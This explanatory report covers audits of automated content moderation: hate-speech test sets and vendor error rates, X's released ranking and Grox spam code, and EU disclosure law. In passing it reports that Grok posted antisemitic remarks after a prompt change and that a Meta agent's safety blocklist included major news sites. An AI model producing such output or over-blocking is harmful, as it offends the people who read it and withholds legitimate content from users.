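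Test sets contain mistakes too. When Mazzoni and Failla reused HateModerate in 2026, they merged exact duplicates and removed two sentences with contradictory labels. They also left out 175 sentences that fell under more than one guideline, because their models could assign only one.

### The same test in another language

Auditors can translate a test set to check whether a service protects speakers of different languages equally. But translation can make a sentence milder or harsher, and some expressions have no counterpart in other languages. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages with cases that native speakers wrote by hand. The set contains 36,582 cases, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023).

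The multilingual version leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Perspective correctly classified only 28% of the reclaimed slurs in the English original. A service could therefore score equally well in all ten languages without being tested on one of the hardest kinds of content. The test cases are also hand-written, so a service may score lower in Arabic than in Mandarin simply because the Arabic sentences are harder.

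Most of the large audits cover only English, including the 2024 audit of five services. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) also covers only English, but it cites an earlier study which found that ChatGPT detected hate speech poorly in English and worse in other languages.

### Error rates at five vendors

Besides running the swap test, Hartmann and colleagues measured error rates on four collections of labelled texts, each half hateful and half harmless. The next table covers two of them. Civil Comments consists of fairly long reader comments, and the abuse in them is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) concentrates on stereotypes and insinuation. Each cell gives the share of harmless texts flagged, then the share of hateful texts missed.

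| Service | Civil Comments | SBIC |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% / 8% | 13% / 25% |
| Google Natural Language | 58% / 2% | 50% / 22% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20% / 28% | 32% / 42% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17% / 26% | 9% / 53% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 22% / 55% |

All five services missed far more hate when it was implicit. Google's service flagged far too much. On a third collection, ToxiGen, it flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

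Perspective's performance varied widely with the choice of texts. Its AUC, the probability that it scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, was 97% on Civil Comments. This is in line with the 97–99% that Jigsaw reports, but Jigsaw also published Civil Comments. On the other three collections, the AUC was between 70% and 83%.

To find which words caused the errors, the researchers hid words in each misclassified text and recorded how the score changed, which took more than a million queries. Names of groups were among the words that contributed most to wrongful flags, and for Google they made up 26 of the top 50. This method comes as close to identifying a cause as a black-box test can. It shows which words changed the score, but not whether the training data or something else gave them that weight.

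Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the errors. They judged that 10% of OpenAI's supposed false positives and 13% of Perspective's were in fact hateful, so the reference labels were wrong. They were unsure about a roughly equal share. The error rates in the table are probably somewhat too high, so a difference of a few points between two services means little.

### One sentence, seven systems

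Fasching and Lelkes tested whether seven systems give the same sentence the same score. They generated more than 1.3 million sentences by inserting the names of 125 groups into fixed phrases. Most of the sentences were hateful, and some of those also included a call to action. The rest were positive or neutral. The systems were Perspective, the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3).

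The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 on Perspective to 0.94 on Mistral's moderation service. The systems agreed more closely about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or interest groups. Hateful sentences about "woke people" averaged 0.94 on Mistral's service and 0.42 on OpenAI's.

Those two numbers are on different scales. The researchers inferred from the labels that Mistral's service flags texts scoring above about 0.63 and OpenAI's flags those above about 0.40. A score of 0.5 therefore means "permitted" on Mistral's service and "violating" on OpenAI's, and readers cannot tell from a gap of 0.52 between the averages how many labels differ.

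The positive sentences give clearer evidence of disagreement. Mistral's service scored praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.02 or 0.03. Positive sentences that referred to Black people by a slur scored between 0.86 and 1.00 on Claude and between 0.02 and 0.14 on OpenAI's service. These differences do not necessarily mean that any system is malfunctioning, because whether praise of the Klan counts as hate speech is a policy question. The researchers gave the general-purpose models no definition because they wanted to see how each would classify hate speech without one. A platform would normally supply a definition. The experiment therefore shows the scores a platform gets if it leaves the definition to the vendor, and how much they might change if it switched vendors without writing one.

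The general-purpose models also gave a yes-or-no label alongside each score, and the score at which "no" turned into "yes" varied from group to group. Claude and GPT-4o labeled nearly every sentence containing certain slurs "yes", however low the score. Fasching and Lelkes interpret the variation as a sign of embedded bias. At least for the slurs, the labels could instead reflect a learned rule like the one in many content policies, which forbid a slur however mild the rest of the sentence is.

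### A vendor's service is not a platform

These audits tested services under settings the auditors chose. Hartmann and colleagues had to decide which of a vendor's categories matched each collection's definition of hate, and then used the highest score among those categories. Chance and Chang set Perspective's threshold at 0.7, while the HateCheck team had used 0.5. OpenAI publishes its categories, but not the score at which it considers a text to violate them.

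A platform sets its own threshold and decides what to do with labeled comments. If it only sends flagged comments to a moderator, a mistaken flag may not affect the author.

Some findings carry over to platforms. If a platform relies on Perspective's score alone, changing the threshold cannot correct the order in which Perspective ranks posts. An AUC of 70% on some kind of content is therefore a problem for every such platform that receives that content. With a general-purpose model, it is uncertain whether even the ranking carries over, because the platform's policy is part of the input and can change it. An auditor who tests GPT-4o with a homemade prompt has tested a classifier that probably no platform uses. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, similarly conclude that "censorship-as-deployed" explains differences between models' hate-speech labels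 better than safety training alone.

Publishing the test posts on the platform itself would avoid this gap, but it would expose real people to hate speech. After a few removals, the account's record could also affect the remaining results. Posting forty copies of one sentence would look like spam on a forum, though it is harmless in an API test.

### The end of Perspective

For years, Perspective came close to letting the public examine moderation in use. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and its customers included the New York Times and Vox Media. Researchers could query the same free service. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it was also better documented than its rivals, with advice on what a score of 0.7 means compared with 0.9.

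Jigsaw is now closing Perspective API. According to the *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will remain active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help customers migrate directly to a replacement. Jigsaw said it would handle requests for higher quotas only until February 2026. At the 2024 audit's limit of one query per second, scoring a million texts takes nearly 12 days, so anyone who wants a large set of baseline scores has little time left.

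After December, auditors will no longer be able to repeat some earlier work. HateCheck, HateModerate, the audit of five vendors, the comparison of seven systems and Chance and Chang's study of reclaimed slurs all used Perspective. Other researchers will be able to check the saved scores from these studies but not score new sentences. They will also lose a shared baseline, although Jigsaw retrained the model without notice, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

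The larger loss is the ability to test the publishers that used Perspective. Outsiders could query the model behind a newspaper's comment section, even without knowing the newspaper's threshold. If the newspaper replaces Perspective with a language model and its own prompt, outsiders can query the general model, but not with the newspaper's prompt.

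## Reading released code: the case of X

An outsider who tests a vendor's API sees a model's labels but not the platform code around it. X, formerly Twitter, has by contrast published much of the code that chooses posts for its default feed, the For You timeline, but not the prompts for the language models that label those posts. Readers can study the hand-written checks and many of the thresholds, but they have to guess at the labeling policy.

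The code is in two public repositories, which record every change to their files. Twitter published the first, twitter/the-algorithm, in March 2023, and X last updated it substantially in September 2025. The second, xai-org/x-algorithm, is a rewrite that X published in January 2026 and expanded in May and August. A finding about one may not hold for the other. The evidence about the first is also stronger, because two academics have studied it systematically, while the most detailed account of moderation in the second comes from one blogger.

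### Tracing decisions back from the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), of the University of St. Gallen, audited the first repository as it stood after the September 2025 update. Because it contains about 615,000 lines of code across dozens of services, too much to read from beginning to end, they started with the code that assembles the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the programs and data behind it.

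The researchers listed the components that X had publicly described as live or new, such as the integration of Grok, X's own language model, and looked for the code that connects each one to the timeline. They set aside any component that the timeline's code never reaches. For the rest, they traced each input upstream until they found its source or reached something missing from the release, which they call a dead-end. They also graded every component by how much of it an outsider can inspect.

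The reachability check guards against reporting old code as if it were in use. One top-level pipeline builds the 2025 timeline, but three pipelines from 2023 are still in the repository. Their files refer to 36 parameters that the repository no longer defines, including some for filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Nothing in the 2025 timeline calls those filters, but someone who found them by searching the code for "competitor" could report that X hides its rivals' posts.

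A rule's effect may remain after the rule is removed from the code, as X's treatment of paid verification shows. In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. The 2025 code no longer has those boosts, but the ranking model still receives the author's blue status as an input and may raise or lower the score by an amount that the release does not show.

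Bekavac and Mayer sort components into four tiers:

| Tier | What an outsider can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | The formula that puts an account's reputation on a scale of 0 to 100 |
| Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The factor that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow |
| Interface only | The request and the kind of answer, but not how the answer arises | The component that attaches Grok's annotations to a post |
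| Opaque | A name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which get extra routes into the recommendation system |

The reputation formula starts from an account's PageRank, a measure of its position in the network of who follows whom:

reputation = 130 + 5.21 × ln(PageRank)

The code rounds the result and keeps it between 0 and 100. Anyone can work out that a PageRank of 0.0001 gives a reputation of 82. The code then lowers the score of accounts that follow many more people than follow them.

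In the parameter-dependent example, posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow have a default factor of 0.75, and replies have a further factor of 0.75, so a reply from such an account keeps about 56% of its score. This calculation is less useful than the earlier one because X can override both numbers while the system is running, so the real share may be quite different.

### What is missing around Grok

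In the 2025 code, Grok can attach 13 annotations to each post. Four of them mark gore, adult content, spam and violence, and four filters can remove posts with these marks from the timeline. Others cover topics, low quality, "slop" and political inclination. The system stores the annotations, so Grok labels each post once for all viewers. The annotations and all four filters are off by default, and X has not published the settings it uses.

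Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in code that the timeline does reach. Five of them involve Grok:

| Missing from the release | Question an auditor cannot answer |
|---|---|
| Grok's prompts, the model, and the program that stores its annotations | How does a post come to be labelled spam or low quality? |
| Definitions of Grok's labels | Which labels exist, and what counts as politically left or right? |
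| ID numbers of Grok's topic categories | Which topic does each score refer to? |
| The main ranking model, its inputs and its learned weights | How much do Grok's labels and paid verification affect a post's rank? |
| On/off settings for Grok, a second ranking model, the evergreen channels and logging | Which of these run at all? |

The missing prompts and definitions matter most for moderation. Without them and a sample of stored labels, outsiders cannot estimate how often the spam filter removes legitimate posts. The missing topic numbers matter least, since the released code uses topics only for metrics and logging.

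The other eight dead-ends mainly concern ranking. The release omits the second ranking model, called Phoenix, and the production values of 30 weights that determine how much a predicted like or reply adds to a post's score. It also lacks the service that supplies interest-similarity scores, the settings and data behind the reputation scores, and the source of the three kinds of verification other than the blue checkmark. It doesn't show what makes a post evergreen or which videos enter the evergreen index. The product behind the timeline's video carousel is missing entirely.

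According to a comment in the released code, X uses the label for political inclination only for metrics. Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, ranking input or score adjustment that uses it. Together, these are fairly good evidence that the released code does not use the label to filter or rank posts. However, the code can also log how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each viewer. Unreleased services could read those logs, and reading the released code cannot establish whether they do. This logging is off by default.

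A default setting in released code is weak evidence of what a platform actually runs. Phoenix was off by default in the September 2025 code. By May 2026, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), X's own description of the rewritten system, presented a model of that name as the one that ranks every post. The 2025 default may not have matched what X was running at the time, and it was out of date within months.

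Bekavac and Mayer see a move away from models that auditors can inspect. In 2023, they argue, safety decisions came from trained classifiers whose design was public even though their weights were not. The contrast is smaller than this suggests, because X released its abuse classifier without the weights, the training data or some of the input names, and released no pipeline that calls it. Bekavac and Mayer themselves put the classifier in the interface-only tier, along with the component that attaches Grok's annotations. X did publish the classifier's eight labels, but it has not published the full set of Grok's.

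They also warn that publishing Grok's prompts and weights would not make its labels reproducible, because the labels can change between runs. An auditor with the prompts and the model could still estimate how often Grok flags harmless posts, and X could supply the stored annotation for any disputed post.

Their claims about the code itself are firm, because they give the file and line for each one in an archived copy that anyone can check. But they did not see the code run or examine the 2026 rewrite.

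### Grox and the withheld prompts

On 10 January 2026, X's owner, Elon Musk, promised to publish all the code that determines which ordinary posts and advertisements X recommends, and to update it every month, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. The first version came out on 20 January, and the next major releases followed on 15 May and 13 August.

The rewritten system has separate stages for ranking and moderation. Phoenix predicts how likely the viewer is to like, reply to, report or otherwise react to each post, and the system ranks posts by a weighted sum of those probabilities. Visibility checks then remove posts for reasons such as spam or violence. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, another reading of the code, found that the system selects 50 posts and shows 35, so these checks can remove up to 15 without leaving a gap in the feed.

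Some of the labels used in the visibility checks come from Grox, a service X added to the repository in May. Grox passes posts to language models and turns their answers into labels and scores. *X For You Feed Algorithm* lists Grox's tasks as spam detection, sorting posts into categories and policy enforcement.

The August release made the published code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. It included the weights for the different reactions but not Grox's prompts. Bekavac and Mayer found that comparable weights were missing from the older repository.

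In Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Demoted, but not labelled*, Clayton Bax examined the part of Grox that handles spam replies. One short file loads the system prompt templates from a folder that is not in the repository. A comment in that file reads, "prompts are excluded to reduce gameability of the system." The concern is that spammers who knew the instructions would write replies to evade them.

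Like Bax, the anonymous guide *What's missing* reports that X held back Grox's prompts. The guide also lists some missing rule files and several severity cut-offs, which appear in the code only as the placeholder 9.99. X acknowledges that it withholds some information to prevent manipulation, according to Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026).

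### How the code handles a suspected spam reply

In an invented example, a baker with 5,000 followers posts a photo of a loaf on X, and someone asks where to buy bread like it. The city's tourist office answers with a link to a bread festival. A local shop then replies to the tourist office with the same link. Two accounts have now posted the same link in the thread, though neither is a spammer.

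Before the shop's reply reaches any model, an eligibility filter determines whether it will be checked for coordinated spam. Bax found that the filter skips a reply if the author of the original post has fewer than 1,000 followers, or if the reply is a direct answer to that post. It also skips replies by Grok, by accounts with a high internal reputation and by accounts with a grey badge, which X gives to governments and multilateral organisations. None of these exemptions applies to the shop's reply, so it goes to the model.

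The model receives a system prompt, which X withheld, and a second text, which is in the released code. The second text presents the thread as a numbered list of posts, includes an instruction to refer to posts only by number, and marks the original post as one the model must never flag. The withheld system prompt presumably contains the definition of coordinated spam.

Suppose the model flags both replies with the festival link. Three hand-written checks can still overturn that finding:

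- If the newest reply is not among the flagged posts, the code discards the whole result.
- If the baker had already replied to the shop earlier in the thread, the code also drops the case.
- If the model flagged only one post, the code ignores it.

Here the newest reply is the shop's, the model flagged it, the baker has never answered the shop, and two posts are flagged, so the finding stands. The code sets the ranking score of both replies to zero and labels the shop's reply RiskyHighVizReply, which can limit how widely it is shown.

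An outsider who saw only outcomes, and not the published code, might never guess that a single earlier reply from the baker would have protected the shop. The checks also show that the spam path has plenty of hand-written rules. X claims in its description to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics," which could be misread as including these rules, but the design section applies the claim to judging what is relevant to a viewer.

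The filter's follower threshold saves computing power, but it is also a policy choice, because it makes protection from spam depend on how many followers the targeted account has. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability*, also by Bax, goes too far in stating that the system does not police replies under accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers at all. *Demoted, but not labelled* describes another spam filter in the same file that skips only threads where a participant has more than 15,000 followers, so it may well cover smaller accounts.

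### A lower score without a label

The tourist office in the example has a grey badge. The filter let the case through because it checks only the author of the newest reply, which was the shop. The function that applies the label checks each flagged author and skips those with a grey badge or high reputation, so it does not label the tourist office's reply. The code that called this function still gives that reply a score of zero.

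Bax found a second, more direct route to the same result. In a separate part of Grox, a model rates replies from 0 to 3 in threads where the original author, or the account being answered, has more than 15,000 followers. The filter that selects these replies does not exempt accounts with grey badges or high reputation, but the labeling step does. If the model gives such an account's reply a zero, the code skips the label and still saves the zero.

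X may have meant the exemption to protect important accounts from a wrongly applied label, and the missing record may be a side effect. The result is still awkward for a platform that tells users about labels, because authors cannot contest a demotion they don't know about. EU law also requires a statement of reasons for a demotion.

In this account, the order of operations is better supported than the claim that replies are demoted. Bax read the order directly from a fixed version of the code, dated 13 August 2026, and names the files and functions, so other people can check it. No one else has published such a check. *What's missing* does not discuss the exemption, and Bax's other posts are not independent evidence. Bax traces the zero to the places where the code stores it, but doesn't trace how X uses it to order replies. "Demoted" is therefore a reasonable inference from a ranking score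 of zero, not an observation of a reply being moved down.

It is unknown how often the code skips a label. Bax asked X for this figure, which X could publish because the code counts every label it skips and records the reason.

### "Under the Hood"

Alongside the August code, X released a settings page called "Under the Hood" that shows users which visibility labels X has applied to an account and its posts. Users have long accused X of shadowbanning, or limiting the reach of a post without telling its author. Roboin Blog (2026) notes that X avoids the word "shadowban" and speaks of labels. At first, X offered the page only to a test group drawn from accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least 10 times in the previous month.

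Users download the information as a JSON file, a format made for software and hard for most people to read. Begeek found that the file gave totals for the past month but didn't show which posts had which label. One tester's file showed that two posts had labels for adult content, which hid them from some users, including minors. Roboin Blog, which tried the tool in early September, describes it as covering both posts and accounts. X may have added detail by then, or the totals may just cover both.

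*X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (Washenko, 2026) reports that in September X added restrictions based on local law to what its tool shows users. According to *Le shadowban devient un peu moins mystérieux sur X* (Begeek, 2026), the tool also names the country that requested the restriction, but only some accounts could use it and the format was still JSON. The update lets users distinguish a legal demand from X's own moderation.

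In the August code, each label already had a field for the countries where it applies and another for particular viewers, so a label could in principle hide a post from some people and not others. Bax found no evidence of whether the reply-spam system uses either field. If it does, an auditor who views a post using only one account in one country could miss the restriction.

The tool probably does not show the zero scores described above. In the released code, the service that returns labels does not return reply ranking scores, and the system stores those scores separately. But Bax had not seen a file from the tool and could not confirm that it gets its data from that service. One exempt user with access to the tool could settle this if X confirmed that one of their replies had scored zero.

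Unlike most platforms, the tool gives researchers labels as well as outcomes. If enough users shared their files, outsiders could compare how often different groups of accounts receive a given label. To measure how often labels are wrong, they would also need to know which posts the labels were attached to. Even then, a label's name, such as "spam", is weak evidence of the criteria the model applies. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, Meta's personal agent, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of the New York Times, the BBC and the Associated Press.

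### Whether the published code is what runs

X described the August release as part of a commitment to "setting a new standard for transparency." Its head of product, Keith Coleman, told TechCrunch that people would be "fairly shocked" by how much it contained. He pointed out that outsiders can run some of the ranking system, and said X would consider changes they propose. X deserves some credit, since no large platform publishes the prompts of the classifiers it uses for moderation, as Bax acknowledges in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *X's Reply-spam it's limited, you deserve to know why* (2026). Outsiders would know few of the details about Grox in this section if X had released as little as its rivals.

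Musk set a more demanding test in 2023, when he said outsiders should be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what X will probably show to users. The August release does not meet it. The downloadable ranking model is a small, two-layer demonstration, and X's documentation says the production model is larger but does not give its size. Outsiders can use the scoring weights to calculate how much a predicted like adds to a post's score, but they cannot calculate the prediction itself.

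X also promised to let outside experts in recommendation systems examine the code. Begeek notes that X did not say how it would choose them or whether it would publish their findings. The code for advertisements was still incomplete in August, despite Musk's promise in January. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* expresses doubt that releasing part of the code brings clarity while Grok's role in ranking remains unclear.

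Even a complete release would not show whether X runs the code it publishes. Bekavac and Mayer and Bax both state that outsiders cannot confirm this, and several readers of the Slashdot report made the same objection. The published and running code could differ without any deceit, because platforms often adjust their ranking weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned in 2023 that published weights are useful only while someone keeps them up to date.

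Such a gap has occurred with Grok's chat prompts. SpaceXAI, the company that develops Grok, publishes the prompts for its chat assistant and for the @grok account on X, but not those for Grox. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in 2025, the company blamed a prompt that told the model not to be afraid of offending people. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, could not find that sentence in the history of the published prompts, which staff were updating by hand. He suggested publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. Bekavac and Mayer similarly want X to keep its released code in sync with the code it runs.

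Outsiders can still test specific predictions from the released code. For example, if the coordinated-spam filter works as published, replies that look like coordinated spam should rank lower under posts by accounts with slightly more than 1,000 followers than under posts by accounts with slightly fewer. Researchers could look for this drop in existing threads without posting spam. A drop at exactly 1,000 followers would be good evidence that X uses this part of the code. Finding no drop would be harder to interpret, because X may have changed the threshold since August, or another filter may treat replies to the smaller accounts in the same way.

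## What platforms disclose, and what deployed systems have been seen to do

X published its code by choice, but the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to disclose certain information about moderation. Some of this information, such as error rates, is missing from X's release. The Act does not require platforms to publish a classifier's prompt, as Bax concludes in an analysis for Onyx Digital Intelligence, but it lets some regulators and auditors demand to see one.

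### What the law makes platforms disclose

The duties grow with the size of the service. In the text published by the Council of the EU, some apply to every service that stores users' posts, and more apply to platforms larger than a small business. The most demanding apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, records that the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026. The extra duties start four months after designation, so they apply to Reddit, which has an LLM-based Rules Hub, from about the end of 2026.

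| Article | What the platform must provide | Who receives it | Does it reach the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | A description of automated moderation, with indicators of accuracy and error | The public | No |
| 17 | Reasons for each restriction | The affected user | No |
| 24(5) | Copies of those reasons | A public database | No |
| 27 | The main parameters of the recommendation system | The public | No |
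| 37 | All relevant data, and answers to questions | An independent auditor | Yes, if the auditor asks |
| 40(1) and 40(3) | Data for checking compliance, and explanations of algorithms | Regulators | Yes, if they ask |
| 40(4) | Data for research on systemic risks | Vetted researchers | Possibly |

Article 15 requires platforms to publish a report at least once a year. Very large platforms must publish one every six months and include accuracy indicators for each official EU language in which they use automation. A platform could comply by stating that it uses a language model to detect spam and giving a percentage for the model's accuracy.

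Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons when it removes or demotes a post. The statement must name the rule, explain why the post breaks it, give the facts the platform relied on, and disclose any use of automation. The baker whose reply disappeared would learn that software had classified it as unsolicited promotion, but not which sentence of the prompt had led to that label. This duty applies even to small forums, which are exempt from the annual report and the public database.

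A language model can easily write such explanations, but the earlier experiments give reason to doubt that these explanations state the facts the decision relied on. Onyx Digital Intelligence found that X's spam code keeps only the last 500 characters of a model's reasoning, so an explanation built from the stored text could begin mid-sentence.

Bax overlooks that Article 17 also exempts platforms from giving a statement for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which presumably covers a lot of coordinated spam. The exemption should not cover the shop and the tourist office from the previous section, which had each posted one genuine link. But a platform that has mistaken them for spammers will probably apply it anyway, so users mislabeled this way may be the least likely to be told.

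Platforms must also describe their moderation tools in their terms and conditions, and tell users about significant changes to those terms (Article 14). But a prompt can change while the terms stay the same. If the baking forum's public rule is "no spam" and the policy team tightens the definition of spam in the prompt, Article 14 probably doesn't require the forum to tell anyone.

Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the most significant criteria in their recommendation systems and the reasons for their relative importance. If a spam label moves posts far down a feed, the platform may have to list spam as a criterion, but it can leave out how the model distinguishes spam from other posts.

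Article 37 requires every very large platform to pay for an audit each year and to give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. Because the audit covers the platform's duty to enforce its terms diligently and objectively, an auditor has good grounds to ask for the prompt and a sample of labels. The published report must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and describe the methods and main findings, but it need not include an error rate. The platform can remove confidential or security-sensitive passages from the published version if it sends regulators the full report and explains the cuts.

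### Requests for access, and the fine on X

Regulators have the clearest legal means of obtaining a platform's prompts. They can demand any data they need to check compliance with the Act, and can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. They must protect trade secrets, so a regulator who reads a prompt can't simply publish it.

Researchers must apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status, and their project must concern systemic risks such as harm to fundamental rights. The Act refers only to "data". Bekavac and Mayer observe that nothing in Article 40(4) excludes source code, although the Act doesn't name it, and the same argument works for prompts. A platform can object that access would expose trade secrets or create serious security weaknesses, but it must then propose another way to meet the purpose of the request, and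 the regulator decides. The detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, require platforms to publish catalogues of their data. These catalogues need not be complete and don't limit what researchers may request, so a prompt's absence from one is not a reason to refuse a request for it.

In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), a research team describes applying for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, which is responsible for TikTok, rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved its vetted status or given enough information about its independence from commercial interests. Two of its members already had experience from an earlier pilot on data access. The rejection concerned the team's paperwork, so it doesn't settle whether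 a platform would have to hand over moderation prompts.

The European Commission and national regulators met the large platforms on 19 May 2026, nearly seven months after the portal opened, to help launch the first requests from vetted researchers, according to the Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

On 5 December 2025, in its first decision finding a breach of the Act, the Commission fined X €120 million over the design of its blue checkmark, its advertising repository and the access it gave researchers to public data. None of these concerned how X labels posts. Public data can show that a post has disappeared, but not the label that led to its removal. A separate investigation is more relevant to Grok's labels. The Commission extended it in January 2026 to cover how X handles risks from its recommendation system.

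Marsh and Seiling (2026) report in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* that the text of the decision became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee posted an inconsistently redacted copy on X and presented it as proof of European censorship.

### A database of decisions without the posts

Article 24(5) requires platforms to send their statements of reasons to a public database run by the Commission. The database's scale makes it attractive to researchers, who can count restrictions by platform, date, type and stated ground. Two fields cover automation, one recording whether software detected the content and the other whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

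Neither field identifies the kind of software used. If a platform files 100,000 statements citing spam in a month and marks them all "fully automated", the decisions could have come from a list of banned links, a trained classifier or an LLM with a written policy. "Partially automated" is even vaguer, since it could describe a reviewer who studies every flag or one who approves whatever the model suggests.

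Outsiders can't calculate error rates from the database either. A false-positive rate requires the number of permitted posts, but platforms file nothing when they leave a post alone. Measuring precision requires someone to judge the restricted posts again, but the records usually can't include the posts because they must not contain personal data. Deceptive commercial content is exempt, so the database also omits the decisions for which platforms most naturally rely on automation.

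Changes in moderation figures over time can at most suggest their cause. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that a rise in removals of hate speech may reflect more hate speech, stricter enforcement or a new policy. If automated spam decisions double overnight, an edited prompt is only one possible explanation.

The fields are better suited to catching contradictions, which researchers can do without seeing any posts. If a platform reports that software makes most of its decisions but marks nearly all its statements "not automated", at least one of the disclosures is wrong.

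### How 95% accuracy can mean that 85% of flags are wrong

Article 15 requires platforms to report accuracy, but the Act does not define it. As the first section showed, the figure means little when violations are rare. Suppose a platform tests its classifier on 10,000 ordinary posts, of which 100 break the rules. The classifier flags 90 of those 100, along with 5% of the permitted posts. The platform can truthfully report an accuracy of 95%, but 495 of the 585 flagged posts, or 85%, were permitted.

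The platform could also test the same classifier on a set in which half the posts break the rules:

| | 1% of posts violating | 50% of posts violating |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 90 of 100 | 4,500 of 5,000 |
| Permitted posts flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 92.5% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 85% | 5% |

Accuracy is lower on the second set, but nearly all the flags are correct. Both columns are accurate, and the Act leaves the choice of test set open. For even half its flags on ordinary posts to be correct, the classifier would need a false-positive rate of about 0.9%.

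The breakdown by language doesn't solve this. If a classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate in two languages, but 10% of posts break the rules in the first and 1% in the second, the platform could report accuracies of 94.5% and 95%, even though 33% of flags would be wrong in the first language and 85% in the second.

Appeal figures make the platform look even more accurate. Platforms must report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Suppose the platform removes all 585 flagged posts, and one in ten users whose posts were wrongly removed appeals successfully. The platform would then report about 50 reversals, or 8.5% of removals, even though 85% of removals were wrong. Making it harder to appeal would lower the reversal rate further.

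Wei and colleagues argue that "accuracy" in the Act should mean precision and recall. They reason that the Act is meant to balance interference with lawful speech, which precision tracks, against protection from illegal content, which recall tracks. The proposal is sensible, and precision is easy to measure because the platform only has to recheck a sample of its flags. Measuring recall takes much more reading because missed violations are rare among unflagged posts. In the example, there are 10 among 9,415, so a reviewer who read 1,000 of those posts at random would find about one. Wei and colleagues propose dividing posts into groups by classifier score, sampling the informative groups more heavily, and weighting the results back to the real proportions. In their simulations, this reduced the number of posts people had to read.

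X's code counts detections, non-detections and malformed answers, and Bax argues that X must therefore already have the accuracy indicators Article 15 requires. But these counts measure how often the model flagged something, and X would still need people to check whether the model was right.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 relies more on its regulator, Ofcom. Services must explain in their terms of service what proactive technology they use against illegal content and how it works. Ofcom can demand information, including a live demonstration of an algorithm, and decides what the largest services put in their transparency reports. Ofcom could use these powers to obtain a prompt, but they would not make it public. Britain has no counterpart to the EU's database of decisions.

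No general federal law in the United States requires platforms to publish accuracy figures or explain removals. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most lawsuits over moderation, and the First Amendment limits what states can demand. A 2021 Texas law requires large platforms to publish reports and give reasons for removals, but in 2024 the Supreme Court sent a challenge to parts of it back to the lower courts. The same year, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. If states can't easily require platforms to explain how they define hate speech, they would have at least as much trouble requiring them to publish the prompts they give their classifiers.

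### Google's trial with human reviewers

Companies sometimes publish more than the law requires. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google trial that is now dated because it used PaLM 2, a model from 2023. The researchers started with 50,000 English comments that Google's reviewers had already judged. On test sets split evenly between violating and permitted comments, the best prompt matched the reviewers' judgments about 98% of the time on election misinformation and 90–91% on hate speech, harassment and violent extremism.

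Part of the measured error came from the reviewers' labels, which served as the reference. The researchers rejudged 400 comments on which the model and the reviewers disagreed. On hate speech, they sided with the model 49% of the time and with the reviewers 43%. On violent extremism, they sided with the model 34% of the time and with the reviewers 50%. This is a rough check, because the researchers were not policy experts.

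They then tested the model on a live queue of posts that users had reported. About 90% of such reports are mistaken, so filtering out harmless posts would save reviewers a lot of time. One prompt covered more than 20 policies in simplified form. For example, a rule against dehumanising people because of their race might become a rule against talking about a person's race at all. Such a broad rule would be unsuitable for removing posts, but here a person would check everything the model flagged. The model ran silently alongside the reviewers for 30 days, on 2,700 reported items. At a setting that caught 95.1% of violations, it could have spared them from reviewing 41.5% of the queue.

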